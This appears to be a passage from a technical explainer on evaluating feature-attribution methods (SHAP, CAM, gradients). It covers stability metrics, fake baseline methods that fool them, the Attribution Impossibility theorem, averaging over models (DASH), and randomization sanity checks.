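The metric takes two nearby images, each with its own explanation, and compares the two predictions at the midpoint between the images. Lower values are again better. On 50 photographs, Fake-CAM averaged 3.70 with randomly chosen neighbours and 3.18 with neighbours chosen to lower the model's output. The other methods averaged at most 0.61 and 1.42, respectively.

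Those two figures come from another fake method, which highlights the centre of every image. It also scored a perfect 0 on the old metric, and on the new one it was barely worse than FEM, a genuine method that scored 0.59 and 1.30. The new metric detected Fake-CAM because it compares the map with the model's output, which ρ between reruns does not do.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) tested three trivial maps on 1,000 images: random values, 1 everywhere except one pixel, and 0.5 everywhere except two pixels. The 0.5 map did about as well as genuine methods on Average Drop, though all three maps scored low on two other metrics, ARCC and ROAD. Comparing repeated runs would expose only the random map, because its ρ would be near 0.

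### Why equally good models can disagree

Runs can disagree without the explanation being wrong when each run explains a newly trained model. *The Attribution Impossibility* gives a proof that uses three properties of a feature ranking. Here, φⱼ(f) is the importance that the attribution method gives feature j in model f.

- **Faithful:** the ranking puts j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model.
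- **Complete:** for every pair of features, the ranking puts one above the other.

Suppose income scores higher than debt ratio in one credit model, and debt ratio scores higher in an equally good one. The argument is then:

1. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features first. Say it is income.
2. If the ranking is stable, income also comes first for the second model.
3. Debt ratio scores higher in the second model, so a faithful ranking would put it first. This is a contradiction.

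Starting with debt ratio leads to the same contradiction with the first model. No ranking can therefore have all three properties.

The proof assumes that two such models exist, which is called the Rashomon property. Strongly correlated features make this likely. A boosted-tree model, for example, fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree splits on income, it removes much of what debt ratio could have explained. With a correlation of 0.9 between them, only 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the variance in debt ratio is independent of income. Under idealised assumptions, the model would then use income about 5.3 times as often as debt ratio. In simulations, the ratio was only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth, but that is enough to determine which feature ranks higher. If the two features are symmetric in the data, either is equally likely to gain this advantage, so each ranks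 higher in half the models.

In this proof, a ranking is faithful if it matches the method's own scores, even if those scores are wrong. A method that gives every feature the same score in every model avoids the contradiction, because it never scores one feature above another. The theorem therefore does not show whether SHAP or any other method describes a model correctly.

### Fifty models of the same data

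*The Attribution Impossibility* tests this on a breast-cancer dataset with 569 cases and 30 features, or 435 feature pairs. The researchers trained 50 XGBoost models and scored the features with TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models that needs no random sampling here. They called a pair unstable if more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher.

| What varied between the 50 models | Unstable pairs |
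|---|---|
| Training seed only, with a fixed test set | 102 (23%) |
| Training seed and the split into training and test data | 162 (37%) |

The paper attributes 102 of the 162 unstable pairs (about 63%) to the models and the rest to the changing test sets. But the training rows changed too, so some of the other 60 pairs may be unstable because the models differ.

Correlation alone does not make the order of two features unstable. The largest perimeter and largest area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and 48% of the models ranked them in the opposite order from the majority. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but one is clearly more important, and only 2% of the models reversed the majority order. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, all three correlated pairs kept their order.

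ρ can easily miss a coin-toss pair, since swapping two neighbours among 30 features only lowers it to 0.9996.

Rerunning the explainer on one model can miss instability that appears when the model is retrained. In a further test on the same data, the researchers explained a single neural network 20 times with KernelSHAP, drawing 50 new background examples each time. Only 11% of pairs were unstable, and perimeter and area never changed places. Across 20 retrained networks, 87% of pairs were unstable, and the order of perimeter and area differed from the majority order in 40% of the networks.

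Retraining with different seeds can also give perfect agreement simply because the seed doesn't affect training. With its random subsampling turned off, XGBoost produced the same ranking for every seed. But training each model on a different 80% of the rows, with the seed fixed, produced 45 unstable pairs.

The researchers also surveyed 77 public datasets, with 20 models for each, and found at least one unstable correlated pair in 68% of them. They call this a lower bound because 20 models can miss pairs that are just above the 10% threshold. But 20 models can also produce false alarms, so the true share could be lower than 68%. They calculate that a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold. With 20 independent pairs like this, the chance that at least one crosses is 79%.

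### Averaging over models

The proposed remedy, called DASH, is to train M models and average each feature's importance over them:

φ̄ⱼ = (1/M) Σ φⱼ(fᵢ)

If two features are interchangeable, their averages approach the same value as the number of models grows, so the ranking should show a tie. With a limited number of models, the averages will still differ slightly, so the paper recommends a test. The test divides the mean difference between the two features by its standard error, and a result below 1.96 counts as a tie. Such a tie may only mean that there were too few models to tell the features apart.

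When two features differ slightly, averaging can take many models to find the order. Let Δ be the difference between their average scores and σ the standard deviation of that difference across models. To get the order right 95% of the time, the number of models has to be at least

M = 2.71 · σ²/Δ²

For perimeter and area, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so M is about 120. The paper reports that their order flipped 29.8% of the time with averages of 25 models, but never with averages of 50. But there were only 50 models, so every average of 50 was probably the same one. By the formula, an average of 50 new models would give the wrong order about 14% of the time.

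Besides requiring extra training, averaging produces an incomplete ranking that doesn't describe any particular model. If a lender's model relies on income and ignores debt ratio, reporting the two as tied hides that difference. In a simulation with five correlated income features, 43.2% of 6,602 rejected applicants had a different main reason depending on which of 25 models made the decision. An average would give each of them a consistent reason, but it may not be the reason the model in use rejected them. For debugging a model in use, *The Attribution Impossibility* recommends reporting that model's own scores next to the average, with a warning about instability.

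### When low similarity counts as a pass

Unlike a stability test, the popular "sanity check" that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018 counts low similarity between explanations as a pass. The tester replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the output layer, and explains the same image before and after. If the two explanations are still very similar, the method apparently ignores what the model learned.

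Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that this favours noisy methods. Their theorem concerns SSIM, an index of image similarity that compares two maps, A and B, patch by patch:

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each patch, σ_AB is the covariance between the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. The theorem holds the expected means fixed and assumes the expected covariance is not negative. Only the right-hand factor contains the covariance. That factor is smallest when σ_AB is 0, where it equals C₂/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂). Random noise has zero covariance with anything independent of it, so a map of pure noise gets the best possible score.

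Although the theorem does not cover ρ, noise has a similar effect on it. Two independent random orders have an average ρ of 0, which would count as a clear pass. Partial noise also helps a method pass. In the signal-and-noise model, if the noise-free explanations before and after randomization have a correlation of 0.8, a method whose reruns have an r of 0.95 gets 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. A method whose reruns have an r of 0.26 gets 0.21, so it looks much more sensitive to the model.

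Comparing reruns would expose noise from sampling, but some noise is identical in every run. Binder and colleagues note that the gradients of many deep networks look like noise, although they are the same each time for a given model and image. A gradient map like this has a ρ of 1 across reruns and low similarity to the original after the model's weights are randomized. In the extreme case, a program could seed a random-number generator with the model's weights and the image, and the resulting scores would pass both tests without explaining anything.

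A good explanation should also stay partly the same when some of a network's layers are randomized. If a pixel has no effect on the unchanged lower layers, it cannot affect the randomized layers above them, so its score should be near zero before and after randomization. Some networks have skip connections, which carry signals around the randomized layer. In one such network, the outputs before and after randomizing a layer were clearly correlated.

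This may explain why two tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs disagreed. Guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients on the randomization check, but better when Binder and colleagues blurred the regions each method scored highest and measured how far the model's output fell. They acknowledge that blurring creates unrealistic images, so that test is imperfect too. They advise using the randomization check only to see whether the weights affect the explanation at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

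### Does a correct explanation have to be stable?

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust, reproducible explanations should help to uncover faithful ones. When a method is rerun on the same model and input, stability matters because a very noisy run is unlikely to match the correct scores closely, even if the method's long-run average is accurate. High agreement between runs is therefore necessary if a single run has to give the right order, but not if many runs are averaged, or if the items are nearly equal and their order doesn't matter.

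An explanation that stays the same when the model changes can be wrong. Suppose one credit model uses only income and another uses only debt ratio. Correct explanations rank the two features in opposite orders, so ρ is −1, and a method that gave both models the same ranking would be wrong about one of them. Xu-Darme and colleagues make the same objection to stability tests on nearby images. If the model's output changes sharply between two images, a correct explanation may have to change too, which lowers its score on the test.

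### Agreement between different methods

Some researchers judge a new attribution method by how well its rankings match those of established ones. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) argue against doing this for explanations based on attention, the weights a language model uses to combine information from different words. They compared attention with five attribution methods on five text datasets using Kendall's τ, and found similar results with Spearman's ρ.

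Their objections apply to reruns to different degrees:

- **The established methods do not agree with each other.** For DistilBERT, a small language model, two versions of SHAP had an average τ of only 0.04 to 0.18, depending on the dataset. This objection does not carry over to reruns of one method on one model, because those estimate the same quantity.
- **Similar explanations can have unrelated rankings.** For a review that compared a film to an insurance commercial, the methods highlighted roughly the same words, but their average τ was 0.01. This applies fully to reruns, where the order of many unimportant words can also dominate the result.
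- **There may be no single ideal ranking.** Several rankings may each capture part of what the model does. Reruns on a fixed model avoid this problem in part, since the method's long-run average is a definite target, though not necessarily a correct one. Retrained models have no such common target.

Methods can also agree closely because they share part of their design. On an older type of language model, integrated gradients and a version of SHAP built on it had a τ of 0.97 for film reviews. A flaw in integrated gradients could affect both, just as a bias can repeat in every rerun.

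Neely and colleagues conclude that without an external ground truth, rank correlation only shows whether two rankings are similar. The same is true when the rankings come from repeated runs. They suggest having people check whether explanations match human intuition for the task. But Xu-Darme and colleagues point out that a correct explanation of a biased model will probably look implausible.
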